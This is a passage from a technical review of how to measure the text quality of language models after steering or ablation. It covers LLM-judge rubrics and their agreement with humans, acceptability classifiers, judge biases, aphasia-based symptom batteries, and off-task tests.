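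The judge should also score text written by the altered model itself. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for presenting several moral viewpoints. The system steers a model towards values such as fairness or tradition, and a main model then writes the final answer from the steered model's comments. A fluency score for that answer would mostly measure the main model's fluency, because the main model could turn broken comments into smooth prose.

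Many rubrics ask the judge to explain its score. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, had the judge write the explanation first. Macocco and colleagues found that asking for the score first made the judge agree better with people. It also shortened each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10, because they could stop the judge before it wrote the explanation.

The last step is to average the scores, which can hide how the damage is distributed. On a scale from 0 to 2, a mean of 1.5 could come from a model that writes slightly awkward text half the time, or from one that writes perfect text three quarters of the time and nonsense the rest. Reporting the share of replies at each score distinguishes the two. Some studies also combine fluency with other scores into one number, and a later section covers the problems with this.

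### What different rubrics reward

Macocco and colleagues use a fluency rubric adapted from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. A score of 0 means the text is highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive; 1 means it is somewhat fluent but has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing; and 2 means it is almost perfect. The judge must disregard relevance, completeness and coherence with any wider context.

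Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, use a scale from 0 to 4. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also sees only the output and has to ignore facts and relevance. The rubric gives an example for each score:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomprehensible | "Tree happy run sky computer always" |
| 1 | Severe errors | "He go store yesterday buy milk not have" |
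| 2 | Understandable but flawed | "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" |
| 3 | Fluent with minor issues | "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation" |
| 4 | Flawless | "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach" |

Scores of 3 and 4 differ only in style, so an ablation that made a model's prose plainer could lower the score without causing any errors. Every example is a single sentence, and none of the descriptions mentions repetition. Xu and colleagues write that the score also covers coherence and readability, but the prompt directs the judge to grammar, syntax and naturalness.

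Research on personas often uses a coherence score from 0 to 100. Izawa and colleagues use one that also covers clarity and hallucinations. The table below compares the three scales on some of the faulty answers from the first section. Its entries are inferred from each rubric's wording, not measured.

| Output | Fluency, 0–2 | Language quality, 0–4 | Coherency, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain it dissolve salts out from rock…" | 1 | 1 or 2 | Loses marks if the errors make it unclear |
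| True statements with no logical connection | 2 | 4 | Loses marks for confusion |
| Salt comes from the Moon | 2 | 4 | Loses marks for invented facts |
| One good sentence eight times | 0 | No rule, so possibly 4 | No explicit rule |

Only the 0–2 rubric explicitly covers repetition loops, the most common form of collapse in the studies so far. A judge may lower the score for a loop without an instruction to do so, but an experimenter who relies on this should first test the judge on a few loops.

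### Classifiers

Judges can become expensive when an experimenter tests many layers at many intervention strengths. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) had this problem in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, where they steered 14 models towards and away from personality traits. They raised the strength step by step with no fixed upper limit and used a classifier to decide when to stop.

The classifier was RoBERTa-large, trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of English sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It scores a text from 0 to 1, and Blas and colleagues normally count a text as fluent if it scores at least 0.95.

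For the steering tests, they compared the scores with those of the unsteered model instead. They stopped the search if the mean fell below 95% of the unsteered mean, or if more than 5% of replies scored below 90% of the unsteered mean. The second rule detects damage that barely changes the mean. Suppose the unsteered mean is 0.98, and steering halves the scores of 6% of the replies and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean falls by only about 3%, which is within the limit, but the search stops because more than 5% of replies now score below 0.882, which is 90% of the unsteered mean.

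Using the intact model's score as a baseline also makes the classifier fairer to unusual writing. If the intact model writes informal text that the classifier scores at 0.90, a fixed cut-off of 0.95 would reject even the intact model.

An acceptability classifier could pass a text's sentences one by one even if the text as a whole makes little sense. Blas and colleagues show an essay about the film *Finding Nemo* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote while they switched between three steering vectors, one of them for sadism. They present it as fluent and smoothly connected. But Nemo's father, Marlin, enjoys his son's suffering in the middle of the essay, is called Martin near the end, and meets a fish who is "optimistic, friendly, and optimistic". The essay makes little sense as a whole, although most of its sentences are grammatical.

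A second problem arises when the same classifier both chooses the settings and provides the evidence that they are safe. Blas and colleagues kept only the settings that the classifier accepted, then used the same classifier to report that steering had negligible effects on fluency up to those strengths. They also read many replies and found them fluent and coherent. A separate judge for the final settings would strengthen the claim, but it would need longer replies than those in the search, which were limited to 64 tokens.

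Gibberish detectors are classifiers that separate ordinary text from random characters or jumbled words, so they suit more severe damage. They should work well on the unrelated fragments that Zhang and colleagues' model produced after losing more than a third of its layers, and a high gibberish rate is a clear sign of trouble. They are less likely to flag a well-formed sentence that repeats, or a fluent answer to the wrong question, so a low rate is only weak evidence that text is usable.

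Comparing the meaning of the prompt and the reply takes less compute and gives a rough measure of relevance. Macocco and colleagues turned each into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and computed the cosine similarity. Replies that merely echo the prompt can score highly on this measure. One model, asked to describe a sound, defined the word "sound" instead and scored 0.66, while a reply that properly described an innovation, as asked, scored 0.49.

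### How well a judge agrees with people

Macocco and colleagues provide the most detailed test of a fluency judge on altered models. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. They compared six conditions:

- no intervention
- a prompt that described the desired behaviour
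- brief fine-tuning on example sentences
- ITI, the method of shifting activations described in the section on perplexity
- CAA, which adds the average difference between contrasting examples to the activations
- Linear AcT, which applies a linear map to the activations so that they resemble those for the desired text

In one task, the models had to bring up one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, while answering general prompts such as "Tell a story". Each model generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each concept and condition. In the other task, the models had to avoid toxic language after prompts designed to provoke it. The judge was OLMo2-32B-IT.

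To check the judge, they divided 1,200 randomly chosen continuations from the concept task among themselves and scored them with the same rubrics, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. They also scored 200 continuations for toxicity. Their table of results covers 1,188 of the 1,200:

| Quality | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
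| Fluency | 84.5% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 0.62 |
| Presence of the concept | 83.5% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Following the instruction | 68.8% | 27.4% | 3.8% | 0.46 |
| Absence of toxicity | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0% | 0.86 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The version used here is

κ = 1 − D / D_chance

where D is the average gap between the two scores for a text, and D_chance is the average gap to expect if the judge gave the same mix of scores but assigned them to texts at random. For fluency, D is 0.17 points, and the reported kappa implies that D_chance is about 0.44.

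The judge's scores were closer to the human scores on fluency than on the presence of the concept, where the average gap was 0.21. Kappa was still lower for fluency because the fluency scores varied less. If most texts score 2, a judge that always answers 2 will usually be right, so agreement raises kappa less. A kappa of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that the judge was wrong 38% of the time. The human scorers had an average kappa of 0.82 with one another on 30 shared examples, across all the qualities.

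More than half of the one-point disagreements about following instructions arose because the model explained the instruction instead of carrying it out. For instance, when asked to "Explain a belief", it defined what a belief is. In 176 cases, mostly of this kind, the judge gave 2 and the person gave 1. The published rubric gives such replies a 1, so if the judge used that wording, stating the rule was not enough to make the judge apply it consistently. Macocco and colleagues report that without this pattern, agreement on following instructions would be close to agreement on the other qualities.

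This test is stronger than the one by Izawa and colleagues, whose human readers compared very coherent texts with very incoherent ones. Its random sample also contains borderline texts, which a judge is most likely to get wrong. But the researchers did the human scoring themselves, and their sample of continuations from steering, prompting and fine-tuning may contain few examples of the damage that ablation causes.

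#### What the judge found

In the base models, steering that succeeded in bringing up the concept made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt, at least partly because of repetition. The sentence about being a carrot in the previous section came from SmolLM3-3B, which repeated it when steered towards carrots with Linear AcT. Prompting and fine-tuning brought up the concepts with less damage, but steering was better at removing toxicity.

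The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent under steering, with average scores close to 2, but they hardly mentioned the concepts. A high fluency score can therefore mean that an intervention did nothing, so papers should report fluency alongside the target effect. Instruction-tuned models can still become incoherent under stronger steering, as Izawa and colleagues found with two of them.

#### Cheap measures compared with the judge

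Macocco and colleagues then tested whether simpler measures would rank the results the same way as judged fluency. They averaged each measure within each of the 48 combinations of eight models and six conditions, then computed Spearman correlations across the combinations. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two measures produce the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with judged fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for type-token ratio.

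Perplexity failed partly because of the repetition trap, in which repetitive text gets a low perplexity. OLMo2-13B, which computed the perplexities, assigned 4.3 to a loop of "carrots are carrot". Fluent text scored both low (5.2 for two plain sentences about carrots as food) and high (50.3 for the question "What is the sound of the carrot?").

The result for type-token ratio is less general than it looks. The rubric lists repetition as a reason to give a 0, so the judge's scores and the ratio partly measure the same thing. Differences between the base and instruction-tuned models may also account for some of the correlation. The instruction-tuned models' replies were fluent and typically shorter, with more varied vocabulary, which could raise the overall correlation even if the ratio predicted the judge's scores poorly within each group. Computing the correlation separately for each group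 would show whether this happened.

The correlation is also between averages over thousands of texts, so it doesn't show that the ratio can identify the bad replies from a single model. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio is sensitive enough to detect subtler damage than repetition of the target concept. An ablation that makes a model drift off topic or scramble its grammar could leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio can reasonably replace a judge only after someone has read enough replies to know that repetition is the main problem.

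### When judges give misleading scores

#### Truth counted as coherence

A coherence rubric that also scores truth can make an intervention look damaging when the intervention has only changed what the model claims. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found that a rubric they had been using contradicted itself on this point. It excluded factual correctness from coherence but required a text with a perfect score to have no hallucinations.

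The researchers were studying a form of steering that combines several operations, one of which uses a conceptor, a matrix fitted to the directions in which activations vary. To find out what the matrix contributed, they generated replies with the full intervention and with only the matrix removed. The questions and the four traits they tested, including hallucination, came from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Under the old coherence rubric, an intervention that changed how often the model invented facts could also change its coherence score.

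They therefore rescored all 960 replies (480 pairs) with a rubric that separates clear, connected ideas from factual accuracy. For every combination of model and trait, the average coherence of the two versions differed by at most about two points out of 100, and the confidence interval included zero.

This result is weak evidence about whether the matrix affected coherence, because 872 of the 960 replies received the top score of 100, including every reply in seven of the twelve combinations. The replies may all have been coherent, or the judge may have scored too leniently to distinguish them, and there are no human ratings to check against. The rescoring also doesn't show how much the contradiction had mattered, because Razdan and Balamurugan changed the judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the same time as they changed the rubric.

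Running both rubrics with the same judge would isolate the effect of the wording. Scoring a few test texts can then check the corrected rubric. The answer about salt from the Moon should keep a high coherence score, while the list of true but unconnected statements should lose marks. If mildly damaged text still scores 100, the rubric needs stricter descriptions or a different kind of comparison.

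#### Scoring replies one at a time

A judge may find nothing wrong with a short, thin answer when it has no other answer to compare it with. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, studied this in intact models by adding trivial restrictions to 40 questions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The replies became shorter and less detailed. The "collapse" in the title is this loss of detail, and the text was generally still usable.

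For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini scored the restricted replies 3.5% lower than the unrestricted ones when it scored each reply alone, and 23.4% lower when it compared the two side by side. For a ban on bullet points, the drops were 0% and 12.9%.

Some of this gap comes from the prompts. When scoring single replies, the judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and had to ignore formatting. When comparing pairs, it rated comprehensiveness, with credit for examples and a structured explanation, and was asked to use the full scale. A fair test would use the same criteria in both formats. The loss itself seems real, since ten human readers who compared pairs rated the restricted replies 27.0% lower for comprehensiveness and 15.1% lower for readability.

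In an ablation study, the judge should see the intact and ablated models' replies to the same prompt, in random order and without labels. Some pairs should contain two replies from the intact model, to measure how often the judge prefers one even when neither comes from the ablated model.

Pairwise comparison is better than single scores for deciding whether text has become worse, but it can't replace them, because it detects differences that may not matter. The unrestricted reply won 97.5% of the comparisons, yet the restricted replies averaged 7.1 out of 10. An ablated model could lose almost every comparison with its intact version and still write usable text, so single scores are better for judging usability.

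#### Length

Judges that reward detail may prefer longer replies even if the extra text is padding. To check whether it was, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted reply and check which of them also appeared in the restricted one, in any wording. Across 192 pairs from three models, the restricted replies kept 49.0% of the length and 49.8% of the claims, so they had lost more than padding. With bullet points banned, they kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims, so a word count would not have shown most of the loss.

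The same check would work for an ablation, though a language model lists and matches the claims and could make mistakes at either step. The check also ignores good points that appear only in the altered reply. Two replies from the intact model to the same question won't contain all the same claims, so the check needs a second intact reply as a baseline.

Length also affects fluency scores, because a short reply has fewer chances to go wrong. Macocco and colleagues found that extending their continuations from 100 to 300 tokens made a negligible difference to the comparisons, but their steered models often began repeating themselves early. A model that writes well for 500 tokens and then loops would get a perfect score at either length. Scoring separate passages from the beginning, middle and end of each reply would detect the looping and let the judge compare passages of equal length.

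#### Refusals

A refusal is usually fluent and coherent, so a model that refuses everything can score well on both. Relevance is harder to score. The unmodified, instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B answered "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share." The judge in the study by Macocco and colleagues tended to give such replies low marks for following the instruction, while the Sentence-BERT measure gave them high marks because they repeat words from the instruction.

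This matters most when an ablation is meant to change how often a model refuses. If the ablated model complies with requests the intact model refused, its instruction-following score may rise even if its writing is worse. Razdan and Balamurugan avoid part of this problem by recording refusals separately and comparing trait scores only where neither reply was a refusal. An experimenter can do the same with fluency and relevance scores, and report the refusal rate alongside them.

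The judge can refuse too. When Macocco and colleagues asked their judge whether replies to toxic prompts followed the instruction, its safety training often prevented it from giving a score. Leaving out those replies could bias the average, just as leaving out unfinished replies can. Suppose an ablated model gives 50 harmless replies that score 2 and 50 offensive ones that would score 1, and the judge refuses to score 40 of the offensive ones. The average over the scored replies is 1.83, while the average over all of them would be 1.5. Reporting the number of missing scores for each model reveals the problem, and scoring the missing replies with a judge that doesn't refuse them can correct it.

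#### Changes of judge or prompt

Judges can agree on which model lost more and still disagree on the size of the loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three judges compare the same pairs of replies, with these average changes in comprehensiveness:

| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −14.2% | −17.4% | −18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −23.4% | −25.9% | −28.4% |
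| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | −39.9% | −48.1% | −48.9% |

The judges also scored the unrestricted replies differently, with averages between 8.7 and 9.2 from GPT-4o-mini but between 7.1 and 8.2 from Claude. If an experimenter scored the intact model with GPT-4o-mini and the ablated model with Claude, the change of judge alone could look like damage.

Small effects are less stable than large ones. In the conceptor study, two judges agreed closely on how strongly the replies expressed a trait, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the direction of some effects depended on which judge scored them, and the coherence judge occasionally gave identical inputs different scores. Xu and colleagues warn that their judge's scores are approximate, and that the judge could be biased and sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

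An experimenter should fix the judge, its version and its prompt before comparing models, and have it score some replies twice to measure how much its scores vary on the same text. A second judge from a different developer can show whether the conclusion depends on the first. Both judges may miss the same faults, so people should also score a random sample of the replies, with enough from the ablated model to include the kinds of damage the ablation causes.

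## Scoring ablated models with tests for aphasia

A fluency judge would probably give the lowest score both to a reply that repeats "the" eighty times and to one full of invented words, even though the two fail in different ways. Clinicians need more detail than a single score to describe people who lose language after brain damage, so they record a profile of symptoms for each patient. Several research groups have recently used the same symptoms to describe how ablated models fail.

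### Aphasia and the tests for it

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, for example from a stroke or a tumour. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, but they understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. People with anomic aphasia mainly have trouble finding words. These types are rough groupings, and two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms.

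The Western Aphasia Battery is one of the most widely used tests for aphasia. The clinician combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. Many tasks need a picture, a voice or a gesture, so a text-only model can't take the full test.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, therefore adapted a shorter clinical test to use only text. It has four parts with five items each:

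- **Connected text:** the model writes three to five sentences on a prompt such as "Tell me about your first job".
- **Word comprehension:** it picks one of six words in answer to a question such as "Which one is an animal with a mane?"
- **Sentence comprehension:** it answers yes or no to questions such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?"
- **Repetition:** it copies a word or sentence exactly.

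A simple program can mark the last three parts. For connected text, an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) marks each of 19 symptoms as present or absent. Its prompt gives a definition and an example for each symptom, including these:

| Symptom | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomia | Difficulty finding words | "I can't find the word for that." |
| Empty speech | Vague words with little content | "You know, stuff and things." |
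| Semantic paraphasia | A wrong content word | "I used a fork to eat my soup." |
| Phonemic paraphasia | A word with wrong sounds | "I need coffah in the morning." |
| Neologism | An invented word | "I need to buy a blorf from the store." |
| Perseveration | Inappropriate repetition | "The ball, the ball, the ball" |
| Omission of function words | Missing small words | "I going store." |

These labels are hard to apply consistently. Five speech-language pathologists labelled 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from damaged models. On the 82 texts that at least two of them labelled, kappa weighted by symptom frequency was only 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the expert majority. Gemini is therefore about as reliable as a single expert, though neither is very reliable. Without the weighting, Gemini's kappa rises to 0.794, but this figure is misleading because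 some symptoms never occurred in these texts, and the calculation counts Gemini not finding them as perfect agreement.

### Ablating one matrix at a time

In a 2026 experiment, Roll and colleagues used the battery on five models with about a billion parameters each: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. For each ablation, they zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one of the seven weight matrices in one layer. This gave about 2,500 ablated versions, which answered 20 prompts by greedy decoding with a limit of 80 tokens. Gemini checked 112,426 outputs, including repeated runs, for 21 symptoms, labelling both the short answers and the connected text.

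One reply shows how the labels work. When asked which object is used for cutting, a model with a damaged gate matrix began "The object used for cutting is a 'kneec'" and then kept stating that a "kneec" is a "kneec". The right option was "knife". The main labels were:

- phonemic paraphasia, because "kneec" could be a distorted form of "knife"
- neologism, because "kneec" is not a word
- perseveration, because the reply keeps repeating itself

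The reply sticks to the question, so "off-topic" was not among the main labels. The profile therefore describes a model that kept the topic and the form of the answer but lost the key word and then looped. But the first two labels describe the same mistake, so a symptom count includes it twice. The labels describe only text, not speech, so "phonemic" here refers to spelling.

#### Attention and feed-forward damage

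At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward ablations and 56.8% after attention ablations. Feed-forward ablations more often led to unclear, off-topic, formulaic or very short replies, while Roll and colleagues associate attention ablations with more problems in phonology and fluency.

To measure the difference in the mix, they compared feed-forward and attention ablations in the same model and layer and at the same strength. If f_i and a_i are the average rates of symptom i after the two kinds of ablation, the distance between the profiles is

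d = √(Σ (f_i − a_i)²)

The distance was 3.73 percentage points overall and 8.05 when the whole matrix was zero. The overall distance is about as large as the typical effect of raising the strength by one step, for example from 50% to 75%.

This difference is clear over thousands of outputs but too small to diagnose a single model. A classifier that predicted which kind of matrix had been zeroed from one ablated version's profile reached only 55% balanced accuracy on models it had not seen, where guessing gives 50%. Only two of the largest differences in single symptoms remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After feed-forward ablations, unclear meaning was more common by 2.7 points and false starts by 1.0 point. The result for false starts doesn't fit the summary above, because they count as a fluency symptom.

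#### How much of this the ablation caused

The figure of 59.4% is easy to mistake for the amount of damage, but intact models have many of the same symptoms. This table gives the average rate per symptom in each category for connected text:

| Category | Intact models | Ablated models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% |
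| Other (loops, formulaic phrases, off-topic text) | 32.3% | 33.4% |

The averages for ablated models understate the effect of severe ablations because they include many mild ones that barely changed the text. But they also show that most symptoms in the "other" category would have appeared without any ablation. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage is better supported, since it remained about the same when Roll and colleagues subtracted the intact models' rates.

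#### Depth, training and size

The effect of an ablation depended on its layer. Syntactic symptoms such as missing function words peaked in the earliest layers, while unclear meaning and invented words were concentrated in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through, and after about 70%, ablations had almost no effect on symptoms. Roll and colleagues speculate that the later layers turn what the earlier ones have computed into words. However, their map of these peaks scales each symptom separately, so a clear peak may represent very few outputs. For example, phonological symptoms had an average rate of only 0.2%.

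Instruction-tuned models had 81% fewer symptoms than base models, although the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar. Some of this gap may come from the test battery. When Roll and colleagues introduced it, they noted that base models can do badly because they have not learned to follow instructions, regardless of how well they use language.

Ablating a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caused no detectable symptoms. When the researchers zeroed 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once, the rate of repetition loops reached 41%, compared with 2% for the key matrices. Larger models may need more damage before symptoms appear, but this test covered only 12 conditions in one model.

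### Aiming for a particular type of aphasia

Roll and colleagues ablated every matrix in turn and recorded the effects. Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a model whose removal produces a chosen type of aphasia.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, disabled parts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and OLMo, a comparable model without experts. To choose which parts, they fine-tuned copies of each model on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the training error depends on that weight. They added up the absolute values for each part, then disabled the highest-scoring parts (up to 2%) in the original model. These parts were experts in OLMoE and groups of feed-forward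 neurons in OLMo. In the main test, they overwrote the weights with random values instead of zeroing them.

They scored the results with the items of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. In the standard weighting, the quotient is

AQ = 2 × (speech + comprehension + repetition + naming)

with speech scored out of 20 and the other three out of 10 each. The quotient fell steadily as they disabled more parts, and it fell further than after random damage of the same size. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke-linked parts lowered it faster than damage to the Broca-linked parts, but in OLMo the two had similar effects.

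When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered only "Yes" after the Broca-linked damage, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." after the Wernicke-linked damage. Models with random damage gave normal answers.

The larger fall in the quotient shows that the chosen parts matter, but they may matter for all language, because parts with large weights and gradients are likely to be important for ordinary text too. Using healthy people's speech to select parts the same way would test this.

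The quotient also can't show which type of aphasia a model resembles. It drops by 10 points whether a model loses half its naming score or half its repetition score. The evidence for distinct types therefore comes mainly from the sample replies, and a reply such as "Yes" is too short to show broken grammar. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two types apart, and it assigned 80% to 95% of generated texts to the intended type. But those texts came from the fine-tuned models, not the damaged ones.

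The clinical cut-off is not much help either, because the undamaged models scored only slightly above it, between 93.97 and 94.82. Losing about one point would be enough for a diagnosis of aphasia.

#### A separate class for machine failures

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) sorts model output into five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets. Without the last class, the classifier would have to label a string of brackets as healthy speech or a type of aphasia. The paper uses the aphasia types only to categorize failures, and doesn't assume that parts of a model correspond to areas of the brain.

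They used the classifier to search for attention heads to ablate while the model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich:

1. Ablate each head alone and rank the heads by the probability the classifier gives to the target type.
2. Ablate heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that are not needed to keep it above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 heads ablated, for example, Llama-2-13B-chat's version of Cinderella became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", which the classifier labelled as Broca's aphasia. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the ablated models' answers.

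However, the models with Broca or Wernicke ablations showed the intended aphasia type in only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts. More general damage did carry over to new prompts. On the Text Aphasia Battery, the median number of symptoms in connected text rose from 0 to 2.7 per answer, and the median number of correct short answers fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. Since the search had to change only one answer at a time, it could select heads whose ablation happened to produce the right errors in that answer.

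Steering worked better on new prompts. It added the average difference between the model's activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech. At least one of two experts recognized the intended type in 65% of answers for Broca's aphasia and 63% for Wernicke's, excluding scrambled answers. In the same study, ablation left only general damage.

Looping may also explain some of the 81% difference between base and instruction-tuned models. In this experiment, the base models looped even when intact, so the researchers used a repetition penalty. Roll and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiment, so some of the extra symptoms in base models may not have been caused by ablation.

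### Do ablated models fail like people?

Roll and colleagues argue that ablated models share some symptoms with people with aphasia, but in very different proportions. They used the same judge to label 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech. Of these, 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

| Symptom | People | Ablated models |
|---|---|---|
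| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Anomia | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In the texts that experts labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. A rule based on classical types of aphasia matched 50 of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts.

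Some of the contrast probably comes from comparing speech with writing, because people can hesitate aloud or say they have lost a word, whereas a model has to output a token at every step. The tasks also differed, although the pattern was similar when Roll and colleagues compared only human narratives with the models' connected text.

Another test checked whether ablating Gemma shifted its predictions toward aphasic speech. The intact model gave higher probability to responses from healthy speakers than to responses from people with aphasia, and this difference stayed about the same after ablating a key or gate matrix. Unexpectedly, both ablations made both kinds of response more probable. Zeroing the gate matrix reduced the average loss on healthy speech from 11.27 to 8.54 nats per token. Loss on fixed text can therefore fall after an ablation, at least on text that the intact model predicts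 very badly.

#### Evidence from picture naming

Models that name pictures provide evidence of a closer resemblance. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a model could reproduce the mix of naming errors made by individual stroke survivors. However, the model produced far fewer formal paraphasias (real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat") than patients who mainly make such errors. Matching a patient requires searching for suitable damage, so a match is easier to find when there are more settings to try.

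Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested whether 88 people with aphasia and a damaged model, LLaVA 1.6, had difficulty with the same pictures in a set of 175. This test is stricter than comparing the proportion of each type of error, because a model could match a patient's proportions while making the errors on different pictures. They damaged the model by multiplying weights by random noise, which distorts a part's contribution without removing it, so the results may not carry over to ablation.

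The model and the patients tended to give the same type of response to the same pictures in six of eight response categories, including correct answers, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. In the other two categories, formal errors and invented words unrelated to the target, the correlations were about 0.1 and not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference because the model chooses between words by meaning but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. Even the strongest correlation leaves three quarters of the variation between pictures unexplained. Some of the overlap may also have a simpler cause, such as rare words being harder for both.

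#### How both sides can be right

Picture naming leaves little room for loops or drift, the most common failures in longer text, because the model gives a short answer that has to fit one of eight categories. A damaged model could therefore struggle with some of the same words as a patient with aphasia but produce longer text that doesn't resemble the patient's.

Roll and colleagues compared symptom profiles by cosine similarity, which ignores how common the symptoms are overall. If one profile has rates of 40%, 20% and 10% and another has 4%, 2% and 1%, their similarity is 1. The two columns in the table above have a cosine similarity of 0.63, although anomia is 74 times as common in people.

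A high similarity to one type of aphasia may not be specific to that type. After Roll and colleagues centred the profiles, the profile for key-matrix ablations was, of the aphasia types, most similar to anomic aphasia, at 0.81, but its similarity to healthy speakers was 0.70. Reporting only the best match would overstate how much the model resembles a patient.

### Symptom profiles as a measure of text quality

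Symptom labels are useful even if ablated models have nothing like human aphasia, because they record loops, broken grammar and drift from the prompt separately, whereas a single fluency score combines them. The labels can also show whether repetition is the main problem. If it is, counting repeats may be enough to track the damage.

However, the labels depend heavily on the judge. When Gemma 4 E2B rescored 300 outputs for ten symptoms, it agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.455 because most symptoms were absent. In one comparison of key-matrix and feed-forward ablations, the two judges found differences of similar size (9.9 and 9.2 percentage points) but disagreed about which symptoms were more common after which ablation. The cosine similarity between their sets of differences was −0.38. A Qwen model agreed with Gemini hardly more than expected by chance (kappa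 0.026). The evidence that two ablations have different effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular symptom.

A repetition penalty can also change the profile. In Gemma, sampling with a penalty of 1.2 removed the loops that gate ablations had caused under greedy decoding.

The battery also works poorly on the most severe damage. When Roll and colleagues zeroed the gate matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma, the average reply shrank from about 27 words to one, and the output was only punctuation. Random damage of the same size left replies at about 27 words. Yet 90% of the punctuation-only outputs had at least one symptom, compared with 97% of the outputs after random damage. A string of commas contains no wrong words or missing endings, so few of the labels apply to it. An extra label for unusable output, like the class for model scrambles, would help.

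The 80-token limit hides any loop or contradiction that would start later, and yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a reply that repeats one phrase from a reply that is all repetition. Scoring longer replies by the share of text each symptom affects would measure the damage better. Most of the evidence also comes from models with about a billion parameters, so if a larger model shows no symptoms after a small ablation, these prompts may just be too easy to reveal the damage.

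## Off-task tests and control ablations

A symptom profile describes how an ablated model's text went wrong, but not why. Suppose an experimenter zeroes ten attention heads to stop a model from insulting people, and the insults stop but the model's essays become vague. Those heads may have contributed to both insults and essays. Alternatively, removing any ten heads might have hurt the essays, or the zeros themselves might have disrupted the later layers. Off-task tests measure how far the damage extends, and control ablations help separate these explanations.

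### Choosing the tests

Each off-task test detects some kinds of damage and misses others, so experimenters usually need several.

| Test | Damage it can catch | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free replies to unrelated prompts | Loops, broken grammar and drift away from the target topic | Rare failures, and fluent mistakes that nobody checks |
| Knowledge benchmark | Lost facts, or a lost ability to rank answers | Text that falls apart when the model has to write |
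| Instruction following | Ignored formats, lengths or required words | Nonsense that happens to meet the requirement |
| Relevance to the prompt | Replies that abandon the question | Errors in a reply that stays on topic |
| Calibration | Changes in confidence that leave the answers the same | Low accuracy matched by low confidence |
| Neighbouring behaviours | Side effects on related traits or skills | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |

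Passing a small set of unrelated prompts is limited evidence that a model has no off-task damage. If a model fails on 6% of ordinary prompts, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

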